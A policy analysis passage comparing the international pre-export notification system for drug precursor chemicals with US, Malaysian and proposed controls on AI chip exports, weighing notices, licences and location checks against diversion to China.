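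### Notices for chemicals outside the tables

The INCB's main response to substitution within the notification system is PEN Online Light. Its total rose from almost 1,700 notices in November 2024 to 2,400 in July 2025. The 15 exporting governments sent roughly 70 notices a month before November 2024 and have sent about 80 a month since, which is steady growth but from a very low level.

Importing governments objected to some 220 of the first 1,700 notices in the voluntary system, or about 13 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the main system in the latest year. Most of these objections concerned the three chemicals with the most notices: GBL, caustic soda and acetic acid. The INCB interprets the objections as a sign that governments are worried about certain chemicals entering their territory. It does not report how many shipments were withheld. An exporting government may have no legal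 power to hold a chemical that neither the treaty nor its own law controls, so an objection in the voluntary system may be less likely to stop a shipment than one in the main system.

An importing government can still learn from the notices about companies it has never dealt with. Some firms trade only in non-scheduled chemicals, so they do not appear on the registers kept under article 12. If one of them suddenly starts to import large quantities, officials can ask what it does with the chemicals.

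For many common industrial chemicals, the INCB considers it unfeasible to monitor all trade closely and wants governments and companies to focus on suspicious orders. PEN Online Light is even less useful against designer precursors, because their makers have no reason to tell a government what they are shipping.

### Control of whole groups

Some governments now control families of related chemicals, so that a small change to a molecule no longer takes it outside the law. Canada has extended its listing of one fentanyl precursor to all the chemical's derivatives and analogues, including 1-boc-4-piperidone. In September 2024 China placed whole families of amphetamine and ecstasy precursors under control, while the international tables name only some of the chemicals in those families. The EU's proposed ban on designer precursors could also cover families.

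Group listing lets governments control related chemicals without waiting for each one to turn up in a laboratory. It has little effect on lawful trade when no chemical in the group has a known legitimate use, but a broad definition can also cover chemicals that honest companies need. Customs officers may also fail to recognize a controlled chemical, because the name on its shipping document may not appear on any list. The INCB keeps a list of chemicals covered by its own broader definitions, which it shares with the authorities but does not publish.

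Even individually listed chemicals can be hard to identify in trade records. Customs services classify goods by codes from the Harmonized System, an international catalogue whose next edition is due in 2028. Until then, the 18 chemicals listed in 2024 have no international codes of their own unless governments adopt temporary ones.

Traffickers can also respond to a group listing by moving to a different stage of production. According to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*, after China controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, suppliers began to trade in their precursors and production moved closer to the North American market.

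### China's lists for named destinations

China also controls some exports by destination. On 10 November 2025 it began requiring permits for 13 chemicals bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada, according to China Daily's *China tightens precursor chemical exports to US, Mexico, Canada* (2025). According to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it added three fentanyl-related precursors in May 2026 and two more chemicals in September, bringing the total to 18.

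These controls can begin much faster than international ones. The November 2025 and September 2026 changes took effect the day they were announced, whereas international listings have a 180-day delay. But the speed depends on political will. The first two rounds followed meetings between Presidents Xi and Trump, and the third came just before another, so the list could stop growing if relations worsen.

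Requiring permits only for particular destinations spares most of China's lawful customers extra paperwork, but gives traffickers a reason to declare a different destination. A seller who can't get a permit for Mexico could ship to a company in a country for which China requires none and have the goods forwarded. That country's authorities should learn of the shipment through PEN Online if the chemical is in Table I and the country has asked for notices, but if the chemical is not in the tables, they will learn of it only if China sends a voluntary notice.

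## Advance notice in the rules and proposals for AI chips

AI chips, like precursors, can reach barred buyers through third countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 exporters could in practice ship them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. The US rules that now cover this route rely on licences from the US government and on reports and notifications sent to it. The importing country's government has a much smaller role than it does under article 12.

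### Megaspeed and the route through South-East Asia

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese company Megaspeed. Some of the chips may have ended up in China. On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces chip export rules, added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. Three of the seven have "Megaspeed" in their names, according to *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

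It is unclear how many chips reached China, if any did. The $12 billion covers all the reported deals, and an Entity listing is an administrative decision, not a court's verdict. But with a total this large, even a small share going to China would matter. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, 1 per cent of the total would be 3,000 chips.

An earlier forecast gives a similar order of magnitude for smuggling as a whole. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025 if BIS did not change its enforcement. According to the comments, training a leading general-purpose model took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but specialised models, such as those for image classification,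 took only tens to hundreds. A single small shipment could therefore be enough for some purposes.

A Chinese company can't lawfully avoid the restrictions by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. The requirement works only if the exporter knows who owns the buyer. If a company in Malaysia hid its Chinese owner, or if an independent company bought the chips and resold them, the sale looked to the exporter like an ordinary sale to a country for which it needed no licence.

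### Licences for five more countries

BIS changed this on 19 November 2026. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, so its terms may still change after the comment period ends in January 2027.

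The licence requirement also covers re-exports from other countries and transfers within each of the five. A distributor in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence to resell its chips to another company there. A pre-export notification for precursors covers only the international shipment, and the importing country's law governs domestic resale.

Exporters must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies or individuals in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. The same duty applies to data centres and foreign chip factories. Under article 12, the importing government is expected to check whether a buyer is genuine. The BIS rule gives much of that work to the seller, which has less access to foreign company records and loses a sale if it finds a problem.

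BIS learns about a shipment from the licence application before the goods leave, and it can refuse the licence. The rule's summary does not provide for notifying the Malaysian or Thai authorities, and it refers to foreign governments mainly as possible targets of penalties. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. A government that wanted to avoid those penalties would have a reason to check buyers, but it would have to learn about the shipments some other way.

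### Monthly reports for US-owned buyers

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country licence requirement if BIS receives certain reports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file these reports. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one to get the same chips.

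The reports are monthly, and the first were due on 1 December 2026, according to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Monthly reports are better suited to recording past shipments than to giving notice of planned ones. If each report covers the month before, BIS could learn in early January about chips that left on 2 December. That would help investigators trace missing chips, but it would be too late to hold the shipment.

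BIS evidently regards these buyers as low-risk, and a large US company has a lot to lose if its chips disappear. But a smuggler might invent a US parent company, or place an order in the name of a real US company, as precursor traffickers have done with pharmaceutical firms. Officials could detect an invented parent by checking US company records. To detect an order placed in a real company's name, they would have to ask the company whether it had placed it, and with monthly reporting they might not ask until the chips had arrived.

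### Renting chips instead of importing them

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without taking delivery of them, by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule places some limits on such rentals.

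An exporter now needs a licence to ship chips to any country if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 21,000 units per chip, the threshold equals about 570 chips. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among linked buildings.

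The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre operator takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, the operator itself needs a licence, according to BIS. Operators that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt. In each case the applicant deals with BIS, not the government of the country where the data centre is.

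### The exception that requires notice

The US measure closest to a pre-export notification is an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in October 2023. It lets a company ship certain chips to China and other embargoed destinations without a full licence if it tells BIS first and waits for an answer. The exception does not cover the most powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres.

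BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to submit the notification online at least 25 calendar days before the shipment. The exporter gives the chip's processing performance and performance density, and attaches a data sheet or similar document to show whether the chip is meant for data centres. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024), the notification also includes the names of the exporter and the other parties, and the volume and value of the shipment.

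BIS then has 25 days from registration to decide. For a notification registered on Monday 2 November 2026, the answer would be due on 27 November, four days after the EU's waiting period would end for a precursor notice of the same date. By the last day, the BIS tracking system shows either a confirmation number or a message that the company must apply for a licence. The exporter has to enter the number in its customs filing, so the goods cannot leave without a reply from BIS, whereas precursors can leave Australia without a reply. The 25-day count pauses during a government shutdown or a computer system outage lasting several days.

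McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, concluded from the agency's published answers to exporters that companies should not expect routine approval at the end of the 25 days.

One notification can cover several shipments of the same chip to the same end user, up to the total quantity and value listed in it. The exporter may base these totals on estimated future sales, but it needs a purchase order for each shipment. If a company submits a notification for 5,000 chips and ships 1,000 a month, BIS reviews the buyer once, before the first shipment, and receives no new notification for the other four. An exporter of precursors would normally have to give notice of each of the five shipments.

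NAC has stricter rules than article 12 on naming recipients. BIS's *License exceptions*, a guidance page for exporters, allows only one ultimate consignee and one end user per notification, and no distributors. BIS returns any notification that names more. A precursor notice does not have to name the final user.

NAC is probably still available. BIS listed it on the guidance page in August 2026, three months before the new rule. That rule abolished several exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued but BIS never enforced. NAC is older than that scheme, and Gayed does not list it among the abolished exceptions.

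### Conditions on sales to China

For some more powerful chips, exporters can apply for a licence to sell directly to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the change covers chips below 21,000 units of processing performance and below a limit on memory speed, including Nvidia's H200.

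Under one of the conditions in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to the Fudan article, a third party must also test the chips.

The cap resembles the precursor system's check against annual legitimate requirements, but it depends on US sales, not on what lawful users in the importing country need. It limits how much computing power China can buy, but an order far larger than a particular company needs could still pass because it is well below the cap.

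### Malaysia's rule for chips leaving the country

Malaysia has its own notice rule. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, needs a strategic trade permit. The ministry also reminded companies of their duty to notify the Malaysian authorities at least 30 days in advance under a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The clause covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list and applies when a company knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse them. A distributor deceived by a smuggler might therefore not realise that it had to give notice.

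The Malaysian rule requires notice when chips are exported from Malaysia or pass through it. It does not cover chips that arrive from the United States for use in a Malaysian data centre. The notice goes to Malaysia's own government, and neither the United States nor the next destination receives it. If chips imported for a data centre later left in boxes labelled as something else, Malaysian officials would have no notice of the departure, and this rule would not have given them a record of the arrival to check against.

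The government may soon go further. On 12 November 2026, it said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law could give officials the buyer records they would need to answer a notice from abroad. Six days later, Malaysia said that data centres must comply with the US rules. The country has a lot of business at stake, because the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

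### A proposal to track large transfers

CNAS suggested a registry of chips and random inspections in its 2024 comments. In June 2025 it published a more specific proposal by Tim Fist, one of its researchers, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They recommended that companies notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled items change location or owner, if a foreign place or company is involved. BIS would keep the information in a database and use it to detect diversion. These terms come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*.

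The proposal would track chips further than article 12 tracks precursors, because it includes resale after the first export. If a company in Singapore sold 500 items to a company in Indonesia, BIS should learn of the sale. Investigators could then look for chips that had passed through a series of new companies, or for an owner who had bought thousands of chips and could not show where they were.

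However, it would not necessarily provide advance notice. Exporters would have a month from the start of a transaction to report it, and an air shipment takes only a few days. BIS would often learn about a suspicious sale after delivery, as with the monthly reports on US-owned buyers. Exporters would notify only BIS, even if both companies were outside the United States.

Sales below the threshold would also go unreported. The export category that Grunewald and Fist chose includes complete computers, and a server often holds eight AI chips. If each server counted as one item, a company could sell 100 servers, containing 800 chips, without having to report the sale. That is more than the tens to hundreds of chips that, according to the 2024 comments, are enough for some specialised models. A smuggler could also divide a larger order among several front companies, much as precursor traffickers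 keep consignments small enough to be exempt.

Grunewald and Fist combined the notice with extra checks by the chip companies. Sellers would verify customers' addresses, prohibit resale in their contracts and regularly audit their distributors' sales data. They accepted that this would be expensive but argued that the companies could afford it after several years of very fast growth. They also wanted the chips to report their location, which would help against false paperwork because the reports would not depend on what a buyer declares.

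### The worldwide permit rule that BIS withdrew

In early 2026 BIS drafted a much broader system that would have required foreign buyers of AI chips around the world to have US licences. The 129-page text was the sixth version, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. The Commerce Department had sent it to the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates other agencies' reviews of new rules.

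Press reports summarised in the Fudan article describe three tiers:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, would have qualified for a limited exemption.
- Larger buyers would have needed approval from the US government before they could apply for a licence.
- For projects with more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in the US AI industry.

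Among these US measures, only the top tier would have given the importing country's government a formal role. That government would have vouched for a project as a whole, rather than receiving notice of each shipment and deciding whether to object. Smaller orders, which a front company could place more easily, would have gone through without the government's input.

A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the draft could help keep chips from spreading but found the worldwide requirement too broad. He worried that the administration would use licences as leverage in negotiations with allies. On 13 March 2026, eight days after the first press reports, the budget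 office's website showed that BIS had withdrawn the draft. The November rule requires licences for five additional countries instead of the whole world.

### Which government receives the information

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Timing | Government informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for five countries | In force | Before shipment | United States |
| Reports on US-owned buyers | In force | Monthly | United States |
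| Notified Advanced Computing | Probably in force | 25 days before shipment | United States |
| Licences for China | In force | Before shipment | United States |
| Malaysian permit and notice | Announced July 2025 | 30 days before export or transit | Malaysia |
| Grunewald and Fist's proposal | Not adopted | Within a month of the start of a transaction | United States |
| Worldwide permit draft | Withdrawn | Before shipment | United States, with the host government involved in the largest projects |

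For a direct sale from the United States, every US measure in the table informs the exporter's own government. For a re-export, such as when a company in Singapore wants to send its chips to Brazil, the company applies to BIS. The US government then decides on a shipment between two other countries, and it has no better access than the seller to Brazil's company register. Article 12 has no equivalent, because under it a government gives notice only of exports from its own territory.

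These measures come from national export licensing, and the 2025 proposal would add a database for the same US agency, BIS. A chip system modelled on PEN Online would require the United States to tell Malaysia about a planned shipment and give Malaysian officials time to check the buyer. BIS has not adopted such a requirement, and Grunewald and Fist did not propose one.

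## How far the precursor system fits AI chips

Malaysia has asked for some of the information that a PEN-style rule would provide. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government wanted the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes the minister asking how Malaysia could enforce the US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

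A list of past importers would help Malaysian officials trace chips that have already arrived. To stop a shipment, they would need its details before it left, as article 12 provides for precursors. No study of such a rule for chips appears to have been published, so any account of how it would work is inferred from the precursor records and from research on chip smuggling.

### Few makers, serial numbers and large buildings

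Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than make or trade industrial chemicals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of chip transfers that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An exporting government could probably supervise six companies closely.

The advantage shrinks further down the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia's chips are sold directly to customers, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors. A few large distributors supply a much more scattered network of small resellers. A notice for the first sale might name a well-known distributor but not the smuggler who buys the chips two sales later.

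The price of chips makes careful checks easier to justify. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, the eight chips in a typical server cost $320,000, so an official who spends a day on an order for ten servers is checking goods worth over $3 million. But the price also attracts smugglers, who can fit ten servers in a van.

Chips and servers have serial numbers, which a notice could list and inspectors could look for later, whereas a precursor such as acetic anhydride can't be identified this way once someone pours it into another drum. However, labels can mislead. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, in a scheme that used non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines. Each advanced chip also contains a unique cryptographic key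 that proves its identity when it is running, a test that a replica could not pass.

AI chips need a building with electricity and cooling, which officials can visit, while a precursor trafficker needs only somewhere to store the drums. Site visits can help expose a buyer that falsely claims to run a data centre. They are less useful against a reseller, which has a legitimate reason not to own one, unless the notice must name the site where the chips will run.

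### When the importing government wants the chips anyway

Article 12 assumes that both governments want to keep precursors from illegal drug makers. With chips, the importing government may benefit from a data centre no matter who uses it. According to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese companies.

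Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, which The News International puts at RM233 billion. But he rejected conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that the government won't accept limits on non-US investors. A Malaysian official would therefore probably object to a fictitious buyer, but might see nothing wrong with a real data centre that serves Chinese customers.

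An official who does want to object also needs legal grounds. Malaysia's trade ministry set out its permit rule in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim interprets the underlying directive as requiring 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. The firm adds that the ministry might still demand notice in every case. If the firm's reading is right, a company could resell chips to a Chinese online retailer in breach of US rules without having to notify the Malaysian authorities.

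US threats of trade penalties could partly make up for the lack of a shared aim, since they give Malaysia a reason to answer notices. But they could also discourage Malaysian officials from reporting bad news. If officials discovered that a thousand chips had already gone to China, reporting it might look like admitting that the country tolerates evasion.

### Resale and remote use

A precursor is used up when it is made into a medicine or drug, whereas a chip works for years and can change owners many times. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them. A notice for the original shipment would have described a genuine buyer and site. To track the chips, the two governments would need a new notice for each resale, including resales within Singapore. Article 12 does not require such notices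 for domestic sales of chemicals.

A customer who rents computing power needs no shipment at all. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the work that a cloud provider supplies to a customer:

operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak in use × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed. The company gets about 5 × 10²³ operations, as many as if it had owned the chips for that month, without anything crossing a border. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report such totals for each customer twice a year, if the US government limits how much computing they may sell. They also want providers to share information, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. A shipment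 notice could not replace these reports on use.

### An invented order for 250 servers

Suppose that a server builder in Texas has an order for 250 servers, containing 2,000 AI chips, from a data centre company in Johor. The chips cost $80 million at the assumed price. Malaysia has asked for notices, and the United States has agreed to send them and to wait 15 working days for a reply, as the EU does for precursors. The messages would run as follows:

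1. On 4 January 2027 the server builder applies to BIS for a licence. It names the buyer, the site where the servers will run and the final user, and lists the serial numbers.
2. On 11 January BIS sends these details to Malaysia's Strategic Trade Secretariat, the office that, according to Rahmat Lim, already receives notices under Malaysia's own chip rule.
3. By 1 February, ignoring public holidays, the secretariat accepts the shipment, asks for more information or objects.
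4. BIS grants or refuses the licence and tells the secretariat which.
5. When the servers arrive, Malaysian customs officers compare the serial numbers with the notice, and the secretariat confirms the arrival to BIS.

The fifth message goes beyond article 12. Under a rule like this, Libya would have had to confirm whether the shipment in the Libyan precursor case had arrived. It never did, so the lack of confirmation would have alerted France to the loss sooner.

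The secretariat could start with the company register and the owners' names, then look for the site among Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It could also ask the electricity supplier about the site's connection, since 250 servers would need 2.5 megawatts before cooling if each draws 10 kilowatts. Customs officers could look for earlier chip imports by the same buyer and any later exports. They are already helping to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

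The result would depend on what kind of company had placed the order. The outcomes in this table are all inferences.

| Buyer | What officials would find | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New company with a rented office | Valid registration, no data centre or power supply | Objection |
| Company using a real data centre's address without permission | Approved site, whose operator knows nothing of the order | Objection if officials call the operator, otherwise approval |
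| Established reseller | Genuine business, no site of its own | Depends on whether it must name the final user |
| Working data centre that plans to resell the servers | Approved site, enough power, valid papers | Approval |
| Working data centre that plans to rent to Chinese companies | Approved site, enough power, valid papers | Approval |

A search of the company register would achieve little by itself. According to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Its registration would be valid, so the company would be caught only if someone also looked for the data centre.

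If the data centre is real and its owners plan to resell the servers, checks before shipment would find nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to return after delivery and test the machines. If the owners plan to rent out the chips, they may not be breaking the law. Each chip has 21,000 units of processing performance, so they could let Chinese companies use 500 of the 2,000 chips, or 10.5 million units, and stay below the BIS threshold of 12 million. Malaysia has asked Washington to clarify how the new rule treats data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

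### Who should get a notice

If notices go only to governments that ask for them, smugglers can order through a country that has not asked. The precursor system has this weakness in much of Africa and Oceania. A chip rule could begin with the five countries for which BIS now requires licences, since the exporter's application already contains most of the information needed for a notice. BIS may have no application to forward for other destinations. Avellar and Grunewald note that exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave. A filing made shortly before departure would leave little time to investigate the buyer, so notice for every destination would probably require an earlier filing.

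A chip notification rule could exempt small orders. Under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, companies could have sent limited quantities without a licence but would have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million units or more, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Burga equates this with about 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A smuggler could split an order for 2,000 chips into eleven shipments below that limit, so the new rule should count everything a buyer and its affiliates order within a year toward the limit.

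Notices could also help smugglers if officials in the importing country are working with them, because those officials would learn which shipments the US authorities know about. The United States could keep the right to withhold notices in such cases, though using that right would offend the government concerned.

Server builders outside the United States, such as Gigabyte of Taiwan, also sell to South-East Asia. An exact copy of article 12 would need Taiwan's cooperation to cover Gigabyte's sales, but BIS could send notices itself whenever a re-export needs a US licence.

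### What silence should mean

Treating silence as refusal seems more practical for chips than for precursors. If the 2,000 chips wait three weeks and the buyer's cost of capital is 10 per cent a year, the delay costs about $460,000, or 0.6 per cent of the price. Chips also lose value as newer models appear. But the same company may already be waiting for a US licence, and if the Malaysian check runs during that review, it may add no delay.

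Treating silence as refusal would also protect against an office that never reads its messages, but it would give the importing government a veto. Officials could delay a foreign company's order to favour a local competitor, or demand a bribe to answer. A compromise would be to require explicit approval for new buyers and large orders, and let repeat orders from established data centres proceed if nobody objects.

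### A secretariat or a direct channel

The INCB secretariat can compare notices from many exporting countries. A neutral office for chips would add less new information, because BIS already reviews exports and re-exports to the five countries. Its main advantage would be trust, since Malaysia might answer a UN body more readily than an agency that threatens it with penalties.

Several proposals go much further than an exchange of notices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN that would set the terms of chip export controls. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar parties from selling or transferring AI chips unless a central body had authorised the transaction and was tracking it, whereas the INCB has no such power over chemicals.

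The United States seems unlikely to give its chip companies' customer lists to a UN office while China is the main target of the controls. A bilateral channel would be quicker to create and would need no treaty. But Malaysia would see only the notices sent to it, and would depend on BIS to tell it whether the same buyer was also ordering through Thailand.

### Commercial secrecy

A chip notice would reveal how much computing power a company was about to install, which its competitors would like to know. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US agencies withhold electronic export filings from the public for commercial and national security reasons. Malaysia's plans may conflict with this secrecy. The News International reports that the buyer list would let the country track shipments in a public registry.

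The two governments could settle this by keeping prices, quantities and delivery dates confidential and publishing only the names of approved sites. Article 12 already lets the sending government require confidentiality for precursors. A corrupt official could still sell the delivery date of an $80 million shipment to thieves.

### Estimates of need

National estimates of legitimate requirements would work badly for chips. A health ministry can estimate demand for pseudoephedrine from the country's medical needs, but data centres in Malaysia can serve customers anywhere, so Malaysia's demand for chips depends on how much investors are willing to build there. A government that wants more chips would also have an incentive to overestimate its needs.

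A limit for each site seems more useful, because electricity caps the number of chips that can run there. If each server of eight chips draws 10 kilowatts, each chip accounts for 1.25 kilowatts. A site with 10 megawatts available for servers can therefore run 8,000 chips:

10,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per chip = 8,000 chips

If earlier notices covered 7,000 chips, the order for 2,000 would exceed the limit by 1,000, and officials could ask where the extra chips were going. If the company were replacing old chips, it should be able to show officials the old ones. This check is weak at large sites. A 100-megawatt campus could run 80,000 chips, so an order for 2,000 would use only 2.5 per cent of the power and would hardly stand out.

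### Which chips to cover

The precursor tables name individual chemicals, but US chip rules mostly use performance thresholds, so they cover a new model as soon as it exceeds them. This is similar to listing whole families of chemicals. Malaysia's directive also uses performance specifications and, according to Rahmat Lim, applies to qualifying chips from any country.

Developers can still substitute chips that fall below the threshold. In its 2024 comments, CNAS warned that developers could train some specialised models fairly cheaply on uncontrolled hardware such as gaming chips. If a rule covered gaming chips as well, officials would have to sort through notices of shipments to ordinary computer shops.

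Thresholds also go out of date, because a limit that covers only the most advanced data centres today may cover ordinary office equipment in a few years. For checks on customers' use of computing power, Avellar and Grunewald suggest reviewing the threshold regularly or tying it to a figure such as the amount of computing power produced each year. The same approach would work for notices, provided both countries changed their lists on the same day.

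### The case for notification

The best argument for notification is that it requires little extra work and gives a willing importing government time to act. BIS already collects most of the information, and Malaysian officials are far better placed to visit a site in Johor. Officials would also have few orders to process. Even the reported deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which The News International puts at $13 billion, would amount to only about 160 orders at $80 million each.

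Avellar and Grunewald's research supports part of this argument, although they don't propose a PEN-style rule. They rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, because a moderately well-resourced smuggler can forge papers or hide behind other companies. They also think that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A notice would provide a modest form of that cooperation, and local officials could check the papers against the facts. BIS is short of resources, and Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

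Notification also avoids some of the drawbacks of broad licensing. Burga argues that blanket controls have to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, which weakens US companies and encourages foreign buyers to look for other suppliers. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (January 2025), from the Washington technology policy group ITIF, made a similar case against the Diffusion Rule's licences and country caps, while accepting the aim of keeping US chips from the Chinese and Russian militaries. A notice that lets uncontested orders proceed would meet some of these objections, but it would not remove the paperwork. Burga describes the shipment-by-shipment reviews under BIS's Notified Advanced Computing exception as cumbersome for both the agency and industry.

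### The case for licences and location checks

A licence works even when the importing government does not care who uses the chips. BIS can refuse it, attach conditions, and punish a company that breaks them. For example, an exporter of the chips that BIS may now license for China must certify that the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures, according to the Federal Register. A notice by itself carries no conditions, and a government that wants the investment may approve every order it is notified of.

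Some in the AI industry favour strict controls. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic argued that any changes to the Diffusion Rule should make it better at limiting China's access to advanced chips. It also proposed measures against smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it too has a commercial interest in strict controls.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls, such as licences, rely on someone being able to verify the user and detect diversion after the sale, but do not provide the means to do so. Location checks are meant to fill this gap. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Johor within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 800 kilometres there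 and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server. It therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away.

These checks would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the highest annual figure is less than a sixth of the price of the 2,000 chips in the example. Nvidia is developing a system for location checks, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to require them on exported chips.

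Smugglers could try to defeat the checks by rerouting signals or taking over one of the trusted servers. Burga considers this very difficult on a large scale and adds that taking a chip offline would at least raise an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but they base their ratings on judgement rather than tests. Location checks also cannot detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that stays in Johor.

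For a physical shipment, notices and location checks would work at different stages. A chip can answer location messages only after someone installs it and connects it to a network, so the checks can't stop a sale to a front company or find a crate that disappears on the way. A notice would give officials a chance to stop the sale, and requiring confirmation of arrival would reveal the missing crate. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests combining notices with licences. Companies would generally need licences, but those with a good record may earn an exemption if they notify the authorities of every resale or relocation.
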